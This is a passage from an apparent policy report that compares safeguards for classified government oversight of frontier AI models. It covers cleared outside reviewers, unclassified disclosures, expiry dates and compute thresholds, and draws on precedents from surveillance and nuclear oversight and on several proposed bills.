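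A joint committee on AI could easily end up promoting the technology it oversees, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Patel notes that both parties see AI as key to competition with China, so the same incentive exists. A committee that studies AI but does not write AI budgets would be less likely to do this, though it would also have less power.

### Which safeguards have the best evidence

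The strongest evidence favors giving security-cleared outsiders a legal right to see the files. The privacy board, GAO's auditors at the Navy's reactor sites, and the cleared experts who studied encryption policy confirmed some official claims and rejected others, which is a good sign that they were checking. But an administration can weaken such oversight by firing members or refusing to hand over documents.

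Several bills would create similar oversight for AI. U.S. Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would set up a risk board of officials and outside experts, and the commerce secretary would sponsor members for Top Secret clearances. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, and qualified independent experts could test models in a secure NSA facility. But agencies could deny a board member any particular classified item. The nuclear safety board's disputes suggest such denials would matter, and a stronger bill would let the AI board decide which classified information it needs.

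Other proposals deal mainly with access to the companies. The SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A White House task force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Auditors who examine only the developer cannot tell whether the NSA has misjudged a model.

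Giving more people access raises the risk of a leak. Nguyen and colleagues warn that any body with early access to every company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Limiting access to a small group that works on government premises and never takes the weights away would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

Scheduled unclassified reports rank next. Yearly figures showed the public that the FBI's searches on Americans had fallen, and published surveillance court opinions revealed violations without naming targets. Where publication was customary but not required, officials could end it quickly, as they did with many of the civilian AI testers' reports.

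Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: a public rating for each model, confidential findings for its developer, and classified details of what it can do. Patel proposed unclassified summaries of the AI inventories that agencies had to keep under President Biden's 2024 memorandum. President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026, so Congress would now have to create that requirement. August wants a fixed legal deadline for reporting incidents, and audits that cover companies' test environments. Publishing totals poses little security risk. An attacker could use a rating to choose which model to steal, but the companies already advertise what their models can do.

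Expiry dates have a more uneven record. Congress used the 2024 renewal of Section 702 surveillance to write stricter search rules into law. But the surveillance court kept renewing the phone records program without publicly justifying it, and a long national emergency suspended the requirement to renew patent secrecy orders each year. Expiry dates work when someone who knows the facts has to decide again whether to renew.

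The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) described it in July, comes close to this. An emergency order against a model would expire after 45 days, or 90 days if the commerce secretary had made a full written finding, and renewal would need a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and Congress would receive every order and a report twice a year. But a restriction could lapse through delay or a lost hearing while the danger remained.

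Publishing thresholds while keeping test methods secret has one very good precedent, the key lengths in the encryption export rules, though proof that those limits were too weak took years to change policy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would require officials to review the number at least every two years and publish their reasoning. But officials could only raise the threshold, not lower it to cover equally dangerous models built with less computing. The classified tests that De Mooy proposes as a second stage would have to identify those models.

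Cleared advocates rank last because their successes depend heavily on what the government chooses to show them. They helped to secure better records of the FBI's searches in 2018, but MI5's false statement misled the British advocates along with the judges. For AI, a cleared advocate could challenge a classified benchmark score on behalf of a developer whose staff lack clearances. In their letter, the senators ask for a process of rebuttal and appeal. They do not propose cleared advocates, but an advocate could serve in that process. The added security risk would be small, since only a few lawyers would read the file. Advocates would do little good, though, unless they could also question the people who ran the test.
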